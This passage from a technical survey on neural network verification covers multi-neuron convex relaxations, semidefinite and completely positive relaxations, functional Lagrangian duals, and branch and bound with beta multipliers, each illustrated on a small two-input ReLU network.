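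De Palma and colleagues also point out that Anderson's relaxation can be looser than the triangle if it leaves out separately computed hidden-unit bounds. This happens in the two-layer version of the running example, whose output is max(0, y − 1). The first layer gives y ≤ 2, so the last pre-activation lies in [−1, 1] and the triangle bounds the output by y/2 ≤ 1, which is exact. Anderson's inequalities for the last unit use only the box [0, 2]² of its inputs, so they allow an output of 1.5 when t₁ = t₂ = 1. The dual of De Palma and colleagues keeps both sets of constraints.

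They report better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a tenth of the time or less. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes collected results that show the effect on complete verification for oval20, a benchmark with 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Every method in the table splits problems into cases. The first two methods use the same rule for choosing where to split, and the third uses a better one.

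| Bounding method | Average time, base | Cases, base | Timeouts, base | Timeouts, wide | Timeouts, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition dual | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Active Set | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Decomposition dual, better splitting | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% | 4% | 0% |

Active Set needed a sixteenth as many cases as the decomposition dual but was only about twice as fast, because each bound took longer to compute. Better splitting with the looser dual gave roughly the same benefit.

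### Relaxing several units together

Anderson's relaxation still treats the units one at a time. In 2019 Singh and others proposed k-ReLU, the first relaxation to treat up to k unstable units of a layer together. It adds inequalities that link their outputs and pre-activations.

The running example has a useful inequality of this kind. Consider the quantity t₁ + t₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 in each of the four cases:

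- both units on: (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁;
- only the first on: (z₁ − z₂)/2 = x₂;
- only the second on: (z₂ − z₁)/2 = −x₂;
- both off: −(z₁ + z₂)/2 = −x₁.

None of these exceeds 1 on the square, so

t₁ + t₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This also proves the specification, and it is tighter than Anderson's relaxation at individual inputs. At the origin it gives y ≤ 1, while Anderson's inequalities give only y ≤ 2.

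However, relaxing a single unit can give a tighter bound than a joint relaxation. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which needs one unstable unit. Since k-ReLU has no other unit to group with it, it reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the square [0, 1]². Anderson's inequality t ≤ 1 − x₂, where t is the unit's output, gives the exact maximum, 1. In the experiments of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, OptC2V verified more images than kPoly, a verifier based on k-ReLU, on five of seven networks.

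Finding joint inequalities for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz's partial relaxation (May 2026) applies them to just two or three units from a single layer. To choose the units, they adapt a rule that other verifiers use to decide which unit to split. The rule scores each unstable unit by estimating how widely the output could still vary if that unit's state were known, and they take the units with the highest scores. The new inequalities add or subtract the chosen units' outputs, each corrected by a multiple of its pre-activation. There are 4 sign patterns for two units and 20 for three. As in the four-case calculation above, the method bounds each combination separately for every on/off case and keeps the loosest bound, which is valid in every case.

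In a small example network, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which does not show that the output is nonnegative. Adding joint inequalities for a single pair of units tightens the bounds to 0.1 and 26.1.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone and 301 with the partial relaxation. When it used joint inequalities for nearly all units, it solved only 94, because computing them took up most of the time. None of the six networks used only ReLUs (most used the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero), so the gain may differ in size for ordinary ReLU networks.

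### Zonotopes instead of boxes

To keep more of the dependence between units, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, replace each layer's box in the decomposition dual with a zonotope, a set of the form

{c + Ev : every entry of v lies in [−1, 1]},

where c is the centre and the columns of the matrix E are the generators. Its support function is aᵀc + ‖Eᵀa‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. (Their formula for the minimum has a plus sign where it needs a minus.) An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope. After each ReLU layer, an existing method called DeepZ computes a zonotope that contains all the outputs. The smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope is the one that Wong and Kolter's backward pass gives, so the zonotope never contains less information than that box.

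In the running example, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce exactly the diamond of reachable pre-activations, where the two ReLUs sum to at most 2. The dual is therefore exact even with all multipliers at zero.

However, the subproblem no longer splits into one small problem per unit. Maximising a sum of linear and ReLU terms over a zonotope is the same as verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard. ZonoDual, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, therefore divides the units into pairs and keeps only the dependence within each pair. Each pair ranges over a polygon with at most 2m corners, where m is the number of generators of the zonotope. The maximum must occur at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin, and listing these points takes time proportional to m log m.

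Larger groups give tighter bounds but harder subproblems. ZonoDual uses a fast version of the dual while it adjusts the multipliers, then evaluates a tighter version once. The final bound is valid by weak duality, because multipliers found with one version are admissible in the other. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Jordan and colleagues report that ZonoDual gives tighter bounds than the triangle linear program in less time.

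### General cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that every run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Anderson's inequalities and those of k-ReLU are examples, but cuts can also link units in distant layers or involve the switches σ. GCP-CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, handles any linear cuts in the backward pass by adding one nonnegative multiplier for each.

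A cut aᵀt + eᵀz ≤ τ for one layer is given a multiplier β ≥ 0. Adding β(τ − aᵀt − eᵀz) to the objective never lowers it at a real run of the network. The backward pass then subtracts βa from the coefficients ν̂ of the ReLU outputs before it chooses the upper or lower lines, subtracts βe from the coefficients ν of the pre-activations afterwards, and adds βτ to the constant. Cuts that involve σ also change the slopes of the upper lines.

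For the joint inequality of the running example, a = (1, 1), e = (−1/2, −1/2) and τ = 1. With β between 0 and 1, each ReLU output keeps the coefficient 1 − β, and the upper lines give

y ≤ (1 − β)(x₁ + 2) + β(x₁ + 1) = x₁ + 2 − β ≤ 3 − β.

Setting β = 0 gives the old bound, 3. At β = 1/2 the bound is 2.5, which already proves the specification, and at β = 1 it is exact. As with the slopes α, a program can adjust β by gradient steps and stop at any time. (The theorem in the paper misprints the input term by placing the centre of the input box inside the norm. The square is centred at 0, so this term would vanish and the bound at β = 1 would be 1, which is false.)

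GCP-CROWN obtains its cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver, CPLEX, with the solver's own case splitting turned off. The solver looks for cuts on the CPU while the verifier splits cases and computes bounds on the GPU. The cuts hold for the whole input set, so they remain valid in every case the verifier creates by splitting.

On the oval20 benchmark, GCP-CROWN solved every property, with average times of 3 to 4 seconds on each network. β-CROWN, the same verifier without the cuts, averaged 118 seconds on the base network and timed out on 3% of its properties. The cuts reduced the average number of cases on that network from about 208,000 to 2,600. On the harder oval21 benchmark, attacks had shown that at least 3 of the 30 properties are false. GCP-CROWN proved 23 of the other 27, while the best tools in the 2021 competition had proved 11.

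The experiments also compare joint relaxations with case splitting. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, PRIMA, a successor of k-ReLU that does not split cases, verified 44.5% of the images in an average of 136 seconds, while β-CROWN, which does, verified 70.5% in 21 seconds. Adding cuts to β-CROWN raised its share only to 72.0%, where the upper bound was 76.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained differently, cuts raised the share more, from 41.5% to 47.5%, where the upper bound was 53%. Later methods infer cuts from the case splitting.

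### What joint relaxations can express

Joint relaxations can be tighter than the triangle, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even a relaxation that takes the exact convex hull of each layer, with all its units together, is not always exact.

A network with one input x in [−1, 1] illustrates the reason. Its first layer computes u₁ = max(0, x) and u₂ = max(0, −x), and the rest of the network computes min(u₁, u₂) with another ReLU. One of the two values is always 0, so the output is always 0. The reachable pairs (u₁, u₂) form two line segments, from the origin to (1, 0) and from the origin to (0, 1). Their convex hull also contains (1/2, 1/2), where the minimum is 1/2. Relaxing the next layer does not exclude this point, so the upper bound on the output is at least 1/2. Scaling up the output weights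 makes the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing both layers together would fix this example. But Mao and colleagues insert identity layers between the two, so that they are too far apart for the relaxation to treat together. They prove that even relaxing 99% of the layers together leaves an unbounded error on some networks. Only the convex hull of the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

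The tightness of the bounds also depends on the choice of network, since different networks can compute the same function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable can be represented by a network for which joint relaxations are exact. According to Mao and colleagues, it also proved that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds. Mao and colleagues show that, with exact layer-by-layer hulls, every continuous piecewise-linear function on a polytope can be represented by a network with exact bounds. Their construction adds units that clip the output to its true range, so that range must be known in advance. The existence of such networks is encouraging for training, but the construction gives no method for verifying a network that is already trained.

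Splitting the input set can also make the layer-by-layer hull exact. The hull is exact if each part has a convex image after every layer, even if some units are still unstable. The running example meets this condition without splitting, whereas a method that splits until every unit is stable needs four cases. Mao and colleagues prove that the hull never needs more cases than such a method and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. However, they count the cases needed for exact bounds, while a practical verifier stops as soon as its upper bound is at most zero. Computing the hull of a wide layer can also take far longer than bounding many cases with triangles.

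## Quadratic and semidefinite duals

The linear relaxations cannot lower the running example's output bound below 3 without extra inequalities. A quadratic dual starts from an exact description of each ReLU that uses a product of two variables. The multipliers of these products link the units, so there is no need to choose which units to treat together. The bound is often much tighter, but computing it involves a matrix with a row and a column for every input and hidden unit.

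### The ReLU as a quadratic constraint

Three conditions describe a ReLU with pre-activation z and output t:

t ≥ 0, t ≥ z, t(t − z) = 0.

The product forces t to equal 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. An interval l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to the quadratic constraint (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. With these replacements, verification becomes a problem of maximising a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints. Nothing has been relaxed yet, so the maximum is still v*.

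Now relax every constraint. Add λt(z − t) for each ReLU equality and a nonnegative multiple of each inequality, substitute the affine formula for z, and let all inputs and ReLU outputs range over the real numbers. If the vector w contains these variables, the relaxed objective has the form

γ + aᵀw − ½wᵀQw.

The number γ, the vector a and the symmetric matrix Q are affine functions of the multipliers.

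### When the maximum is finite

If some direction v has vᵀQv < 0, the objective grows without limit along v and the bound is +∞. A finite bound therefore requires the symmetric matrix Q to be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every v or, equivalently, that Q has no negative eigenvalue. The linear term must also vanish in every direction v where Qv = 0. If Q is also invertible, the maximum is γ + ½aᵀQ⁻¹a.

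One matrix condition covers all cases. Suppose that, for some number τ, the matrix with rows (τ, −aᵀ) and (−a, Q) is positive semidefinite. Multiplying it on both sides by the vector (1, w) gives

τ − 2aᵀw + wᵀQw ≥ 0,

so the relaxed objective is at most γ + τ/2 for every w. Minimising γ + τ/2 over τ and the multipliers, subject to this condition, is a semidefinite program. It is convex, because the matrix is affine in the unknowns and an average of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* introduced this relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth.

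### The running example

The running example needs only four quadratic constraints, two for the ReLUs and two for the square. Give both ReLU equalities the multiplier λ, and give x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1 the multipliers η₁ and η₂. The relaxed output is

t₁ + t₂ + λt₁(x₁ + x₂ − t₁) + λt₂(x₁ − x₂ − t₂) + η₁(1 − x₁²) + η₂(1 − x₂²).

For λ = 1/√2, η₁ = (2 + √2)/4 and η₂ = √2/4, completing the squares turns it into

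1 + √2

− (2 + √2)/4 · (x₁ − (√2 − 1)(t₁ + t₂))²

− (√2 − 1)/2 · (t₁ + t₂ − 1 − √2)²

− √2/4 · (t₁ − t₂ − x₂)².

The squares can only lower the value, so y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The bound on v* is about −0.086, which proves the specification. The triangle relaxation cannot prove it with any choice of multipliers.

Other values of λ also work. The matrix condition requires η₁ and η₂ to be at least λ/2. If η₁ equals λ/2 exactly, Q is still positive semidefinite, but the objective grows linearly along the direction x₁ = t₁ + t₂, and the bound is infinite. The best choices are η₂ = λ/2 and η₁ = (1 + λ)/2, which give

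y ≤ 1 + λ + 1/(2λ).

This is smallest at λ = 1/√2 and is at most 2.5 for every λ from 1/2 to 1. The proof therefore still holds if the irrational multipliers are rounded somewhat.

### Constraints that hold only on average

The semidefinite program also has a description without multipliers. This second problem treats w as a random vector and requires the original constraints to hold only for the averages of its entries and of their products. It maximises the average output over all such random vectors. Its unknown is the matrix of averages, which is positive semidefinite for any random vector.

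In the running example, a fair coin attains 1 + √2:

| Outcome | Input | z₁, z₂ | t₁, t₂ | t₁(t₁ − z₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1.707, 0.707 | −0.5 |
| Tails | (1, −1) | 0, 2 | 0.707, 1.707 | 0.5 |

Neither outcome is a run of the network, but the products average to zero, as they do for the second unit. The inequalities t ≥ 0 and t ≥ z also hold on average. Therefore, no multipliers for these constraints can give a bound below 1 + √2. The relaxation gap is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, compared with 1 for the triangle relaxation.

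For a single unit, however, the triangle is at least as tight. At z = 0, the triangle allows an output of up to −lu/(u − l), while the quadratic constraints allow up to √(−lu)/2. With l = −1 and u = 3, these limits are 0.75 and about 0.87. The two relaxations agree when u = −l. A verifier can combine them by adding the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program.

The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from constraining many units jointly, and this advantage can grow with the size of the network. The 2018 paper considers m ReLUs with d inputs in [−1, 1], random weights of 1 or −1, and an output that sums all the ReLUs. The triangle bound is always at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

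The proof uses the ReLU equality directly. For a real run, summing t² = tz over the units gives

‖t‖₂² = tᵀWx ≤ ‖t‖₂ · ‖W‖₂ · √d,

so the length of t is at most ‖W‖₂√d. The output is at most √m times this length. The semidefinite relaxation satisfies the same inequality, and a random sign matrix has a spectral norm of order √m + √d.

The experiments used 1,000 MNIST test images with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The table shows the share of images that each method failed to certify.

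| Method | Trained on the gradient bound | Trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Triangle linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Attack (lower limit) | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The gradient bound is the earlier semidefinite method for one hidden layer. Two of the networks were each trained for a particular bound, and on each one the new relaxation certified more images than the bound used in training. The adversarially trained network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, and interval arithmetic gave the bounds on its hidden units. Without the quadratic constraints that encode these bounds, the semidefinite program left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

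Each semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes on a four-core CPU, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. The general-purpose solver was the main obstacle to larger networks.

### An upper bound from one eigenvalue

For a network with n neurons, interior-point solvers for this semidefinite program need memory proportional to n⁴, which is about 10 petabytes when n is 10,000. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) reduced this to memory proportional to n in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. Their method replaces the matrix condition with a penalty, so every choice of multipliers gives a finite bound.

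First shift and rescale every variable so that its interval is [−1, 1]. Write u = (1, w), and let M be the matrix with rows (0, aᵀ) and (a, −Q). The relaxed objective is then γ + ½uᵀMu. Choose any nonnegative numbers κ₀, …, κₙ, one for each entry of u, and let θ be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M, where diag(κ) has these numbers on its diagonal. By the definition of the smallest eigenvalue,

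uᵀ(diag(κ) − M)u ≥ θ‖u‖₂².

Rearranging gives

uᵀMu ≤ Σ κᵢuᵢ² − θ Σ uᵢ².

Every uᵢ² is at most 1, so

v* ≤ γ + ½ Σ [κᵢ + max(0, −θ)].

This bound holds for all nonnegative κ and all admissible multipliers of the other constraints. If θ is negative, the formula adds −θ to every κᵢ, which is just enough to satisfy the matrix condition. The search can therefore stop after any step and still give a valid bound. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the best bound of this form equals the optimum of the 2018 semidefinite program.

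In the running example, rescaling the outputs means writing t₁ = 1 + r₁ and t₂ = 1 + r₂. With all multipliers and all κᵢ at zero, θ = −√2 and the output bound is 2 + (5/2)√2 ≈ 5.54. Setting κ to 2 for the constant entry, 0 for the inputs and 1 for r₁ and r₂ makes θ zero and lowers the bound to 4, which is also the bound from bounding the units separately. The method starts from this kind of κ, and the best multipliers then lower the bound to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

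A small negative eigenvalue can add a lot to the bound in a large network, because its contribution is proportional to n + 1. With 10,000 variables, θ = −0.001 adds about 5.

Each step of the algorithm requires an eigenvector for θ. The Lanczos method finds an approximate one by repeatedly multiplying vectors by diag(κ) − M, without storing the matrix. Automatic differentiation computes each product using roughly as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Treating the eigenvector as fixed then gives a subgradient for the multipliers and κ.

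An approximate eigenvector can lead to an overestimate of θ, which would make the bound too low. The final evaluation therefore uses a full eigendecomposition. On a large convolutional network, this took 5 minutes, compared with about 0.2 seconds per step for the Lanczos approximation.

### The results of 2020

The main tests used networks trained without a term to make verification easier. The table gives the share of 500 test images that each method verified, along with the upper limit on that share obtained from attacks.

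| Network | Data and largest change | Triangle linear program | Eigenvalue method | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

"Adv" means adversarial training, and "Mix" means training on the average of the ordinary and adversarial losses. The CNN-A networks have about 10,000 hidden values and the CNN-B networks about 20,000. Each problem on a convolutional network took up to three hours on one GPU.

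On MLP-Adv, the eigenvalue method's bounds were close to the semidefinite optimum, averaging 0.10 above it over ten images. The optimum was in turn 0.80 above the best attack on average. Better hidden-unit bounds helped more than further optimisation would have. Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN raised the verified share from 83.0% to 91.2%.

The bounds were looser on larger networks, as the wider gap to the attack limit on CNN-B-Adv shows. Linear bounds with case splitting and cutting planes have since surpassed these results. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix, for example, GCP-CROWN reached 47.5%, though on a different sample of images. SDP-CROWN instead added only one semidefinite parameter per layer to bound propagation.

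The quadratic form also allows quadratic specifications. Dathathri and colleagues bounded the squared error of an image decoder, a network that reconstructs a digit from a short code, under small changes to the code. At the same success rate, their method handled changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic did.

### When the semidefinite bound is exact

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, give a condition under which the relaxation has no gap. For one hidden layer, take a locally best input where no pre-activation is zero. Let g* be the gradient of the output there, sⱼ the distance of the j-th pre-activation from zero, cⱼ the output weight of that unit, and εᵢ the half-width of the i-th input interval. The input is globally best and the bound is exact if

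diag(|gᵢ*|/εᵢ) − Wᵀ diag(max(0, cⱼ)/(2sⱼ)) W

is positive semidefinite. Only units with positive output weights count against exactness, because they are the ones that make the maximisation nonconvex. Steep gradients, small input sets and units far from switching all help.

The running example fails this test. At the best input (1, 0), the gradient is (2, 0) and both pre-activations are 1, so the matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. The negative entry corresponds to x₂, which has no effect on the output at this input. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that there is a gap, but the coin example proves that there is one in this case.

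The same paper replaces the eigenvalue condition with a stricter one: each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix that meets this condition is positive semidefinite. Checking row sums takes less computation, and the algorithm handled networks about 100 times as large as standard semidefinite solvers could. The bounds are looser, because many positive semidefinite matrices fail the row-sum test.

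### An exact convex problem that is still hard

The coin example works because its individual outcomes violate constraints that hold on average. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) shows how to impose the constraints on every outcome while keeping the problem convex.

Each pre-activation can be written as z = t − m, where t = max(0, z) and m = max(0, −z). The ReLU then becomes t ≥ 0, m ≥ 0 and tm = 0. Extra nonnegative variables, called slacks, turn the inequalities for the input set into equations. As before, the unknown is a matrix of average products, but now it must be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices uuᵀ, where each vector u has no negative entries.

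Two observations explain why this relaxation is exact:

- A completely positive matrix describes a random vector whose outcomes have no negative entries. If the average of tm is zero, tm must be zero in every outcome, because no outcome can offset another.
- For each linear equation pᵀw = b, the program requires the average of pᵀw to be b and the average of its square to be b². The variance is then zero, so the equation holds in every outcome.

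Every outcome is therefore a real run of the network. The average output over real runs cannot exceed the largest output, so the optimum is exactly v*. The formal proof uses a 2009 theorem by Samuel Burer on quadratic programs.

A completely positive program is NP-hard to solve, although its objective is linear and its set of permitted matrices is convex. Deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is also NP-hard. The reformulation moves all the difficulty of verification into the requirement that the matrix be completely positive, which can then be relaxed on its own.

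The simplest relaxation requires the matrix to be doubly non-negative, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. Every doubly non-negative matrix up to 4 × 4 is completely positive, but some larger ones are not. A hierarchy of larger semidefinite programs approximates the set of completely positive matrices increasingly closely.

In the coin example, (m₁, m₂) is (−0.293, 0.707) for heads and (0.707, −0.293) for tails, so m₁m₂ averages about −0.207. Every optimal solution of the 2018 relaxation has this negative entry, so the new requirement, which rules it out, must lower the bound. Adding √3/2 times m₁m₂ to the relaxed output, with λ = η₁ = √3/2 and η₂ = √3/6, lowers the bound on y from 2.414 to 4/√3 ≈ 2.309. The full relaxation can also use the other entries.

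Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output. It was often exact and usually tighter than the three earlier semidefinite relaxations in the comparison. The 2018 relaxation was never exact. Among other constraints, it omits the non-negativity of the products and the squared versions of the layer equations. Removing the non-negativity constraint from the new relaxation produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000. Earlier methods avoid such errors mainly by using intervals for the hidden units, which the simplified versions in this test lacked.

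### Solving the doubly non-negative relaxation

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the n × n matrix of the doubly non-negative relaxation with YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and two columns. This reduces the number of unknowns from about n² to 2n, and YYᵀ is automatically positive semidefinite. A general nonlinear solver then searches for the best Y, subject to the linear constraints and the requirement that every entry of YYᵀ be non-negative.

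The factorised problem is not convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum whose value is not an upper bound on v*. A separate certificate must show that YYᵀ is optimal for the original relaxation.

Convex duality provides a way to prove that YYᵀ is optimal. Multipliers for the constraints define a matrix S, and YYᵀ is optimal if S is positive semidefinite and the multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions at Y. In many problems, only one set of multipliers satisfies the optimality conditions, so checking S takes one eigenvalue calculation. Here, many non-negativity constraints hold with equality at once, and many sets of multipliers are possible. The set that the solver returns may give an S that is not positive semidefinite, even if another set would prove optimality.

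*(DNN)²* therefore searches for the multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible. If this eigenvalue is zero or more, the point is a global optimum, so the search can stop at the first multipliers that achieve this. However, the search is a semidefinite program of the same size as the original, and the paper solves it with an interior-point method in its experiments, so the factorisation saves time in finding a solution but not yet in certifying it.

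The August 2026 paper reports these results for random, untrained networks:

- With two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, the method found the exact answer in 95% of 100 cases, and the certificate confirmed each of them.
- On wider and deeper networks, with 100 random instances of each shape, it reached the optimum of the doubly non-negative relaxation in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the shape. That relaxation was itself exact in all but two instances.
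- In 0.075% of cases, the bound matched the exact answer but the certificate search ran out of time. The search never certified a solution that was not optimal.

The deeper networks had only four units per hidden layer. A separate timing test used k hidden layers of k units, with every weight equal to 1 and a single permitted input. The direct interior-point method ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden units), while the time for the factorised problem grew much more slowly. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on large trained networks.

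### Functions as multipliers

The Lagrangian dual penalises a mismatch between layers with a linear function, and the semidefinite dual uses a quadratic one. The functional Lagrangian of Berrada and colleagues allows any penalty function. For one hidden layer, the earlier inequality used a function φ to split the problem in two. A deeper network needs one function φₖ for each hidden layer's pre-activations.

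Write Gₖ for the map from z⁽ᵏ⁾ to z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and F for the map from the last pre-activations to cᵀf(x) + d. For any functions φ₁, …, φ_{L−1}, v* is at most the sum of these maxima:

- the maximum of φ₁(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) over x in X;
- for each k from 1 to L − 2, the maximum of φₖ₊₁(Gₖ(z)) − φₖ(z) over the box of hidden-unit bounds for layer k;
- the maximum of F(z) − φ_{L−1}(z) over the last box.

In a forward pass of the network, each φₖ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only F. Maximising the terms separately cannot decrease the total.

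As with one hidden layer, the gap is zero when each φₖ is the value that the remaining layers compute. These functions satisfy φ_{L−1} = F and, working backwards, φₖ(z) = φₖ₊₁(Gₖ(z)). Every difference in the list is then zero for all z, and φ₁(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) is the whole network's value at x. The total therefore equals v*, but the first maximisation is again the original problem.

For the two-layer version of the running example, these functions are φ₂(z′) = max(0, z′) and

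φ₁(z₁, z₂) = max(0, max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) − 1).

Maximising φ₁ over the square means verifying the whole network.

Quadratic functions are a compromise between these exact functions and linear ones. In the one-layer example, take

φ(z) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (z₁² + z₂²)/(4√2).

Since max(0, z) − z/2 = |z|/2, each unit contributes at most the maximum of |z|/2 − z²/(4√2), which is √2/4 at |z| = √2. On the square, φ equals x₁ + (x₁² + x₂²)/(2√2), whose maximum is 1 + √2/2. Adding the two units' contributions to this maximum gives 1 + √2 again, without using a matrix.

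This agreement reflects a general result by Berrada and colleagues, who show that quadratic functions, with a suitable grouping of layers, give the dual of the semidefinite relaxation, just as linear functions give the Lagrangian dual. The inner problems in the example are easy to solve because x₁² + x₂² has no product of different inputs. Maximising a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, so practical methods bound the maximum instead, for example with an eigenvalue.

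The experiments concern networks with random weights or random inputs, where the shape of φ can carry information about a probability distribution. One test measured how well a digit classifier could recognise non-digit images altered by random noise. The score was the area under the curve, which is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. With linear functions, the method guaranteed just 5.6%, because a linear function uses only the mean of the noise. Adding an exponential term for the first layer, which also uses a limit on how often large noise values occur, raised the guarantee to 23.2%.

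## Splitting hidden units into cases

The triangle relaxation is loose only at unstable units, and a unit is no longer unstable once the verifier assumes that it is on or off. Branch and bound splits the problem into these two cases and bounds each one separately. With enough splits the result is exact, so a dual bound that is incomplete on its own can be used within a complete method.

### Branch and bound on ReLUs

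The procedure starts with a single case, the whole input set, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the violation cᵀf(x) + d within the case.
2. If the bound is at most zero, discard the case, since it contains no counterexample.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable unit and replace the case by two. In the "on" case z ≥ 0 and the output is t = z. In the "off" case z ≤ 0 and t = 0.

The specification holds if no cases remain. Meanwhile, an attack or a promising input from one of the bounds may turn up a real counterexample, which ends the search at once. (Both new cases include z = 0, which does no harm because both formulas give t = 0 there.)

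In the running example the limit on y is 2.5 and the unsplit bound is 3. Splitting z₁ and then z₂ gives:

| Case | Linear upper bound on y | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| no split | x₁ + 2 | 3 |
| z₁ on | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 |
| z₁ off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z₁ on, z₂ on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| z₁ on, z₂ off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The case with z₁ off needs no further work. The case with z₁ on still has a bound of 3, at the input (1, 1), so the verifier splits that case on z₂. The three resulting cases cover the square, and each has a bound of 2, so the requirement holds.

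A verifier that runs out of time still has a sound bound on v*. It is the largest bound among the cases that currently cover the input set. In the example, this bound is 3 after the first split and 2 after the second.

### Completeness and the number of cases

Each split removes one unstable unit, so a network with N unstable units allows at most N splits in a row. After that, every ReLU in the case is linear, so the output and all pre-activations are affine functions of the input x, and each split is a linear inequality on x. If X is a polytope, a linear program gives the exact maximum of the violation in the case.

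If this program is infeasible, the case contains no input. If its maximum is at most zero, the case is safe. If its maximum is positive, the maximising input puts the units in the assumed states, so it is a counterexample. The method therefore decides every instance after at most 2ᴺ final cases.

Most problems need far fewer, but exponential growth does occur. It happens with n separate copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, when the sum of their outputs is required to be at most 2n + 0.5. The true maximum is 2n. Since the copies share no inputs, the triangle bound for any case is the sum of the copies' bounds. A single copy with a bound of 3 makes the total at least 2n + 1, which is too high, so every final case must reduce every copy's bound to 2. One copy needs three cases for this, and n copies need 3ⁿ. Twenty copies have 40 hidden units but need about 3.5 billion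 cases. Bounding each copy separately would avoid this growth, but a trained network can rarely be split into independent parts.

### The β multipliers

A split makes one ReLU linear and restricts the inputs to those that put that unit in the assumed state. An ordinary backward pass uses only the linearity, because its last step maximises over all of X. *Beta-CROWN* adds the input restriction through Lagrangian relaxation.

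Give each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. For a unit that is on, z ≥ 0, so adding βz to the objective never lowers it at an input in the case. For a unit that is off, the same holds for −βz. These terms change the coefficient ν that the unit passes backwards:

| Split | ν without β | ν with β |
|---|---|---|
| on | ν̂ | ν̂ + β |
| off | 0 | −β |

The recursion then continues through the earlier layers as before, and so does the formula for the bound, with its offsets now coming only from the units that are still unstable. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound for the case. (The signs are reversed in the paper, which minimises.)

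In the running example β can be zero, because in every case some input in the case attains the bound. For instance, (1, −1) attains the bound of 2 with z₁ off, and z₁ = 0 there. Now change the first unit to z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1/2. With z₁ off and β = 0, the bound on y is still 2 at (1, −1), but z₁ = 1/2 at that input, so it does not belong to the case. Subtracting βz₁ gives

y ≤ (1/2 − β)x₁ − (1/2 + β)x₂ + 1 − β/2.

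For β between 0 and 1/2, the maximum over the square is 2 − β/2, so β = 1/2 lowers the bound to 1.75. Larger values of β raise the bound again. No β gives a bound below 1.75, since the input (1/2, −1) lies in the case and the relaxation allows y = 1.75 there.

The multipliers also detect empty cases. Suppose a network has units with pre-activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1/2, and a case assumes that the first is off and the second is on. No input satisfies both conditions. Giving both splits the same β adds

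−β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂ − 1/2) = −β/2

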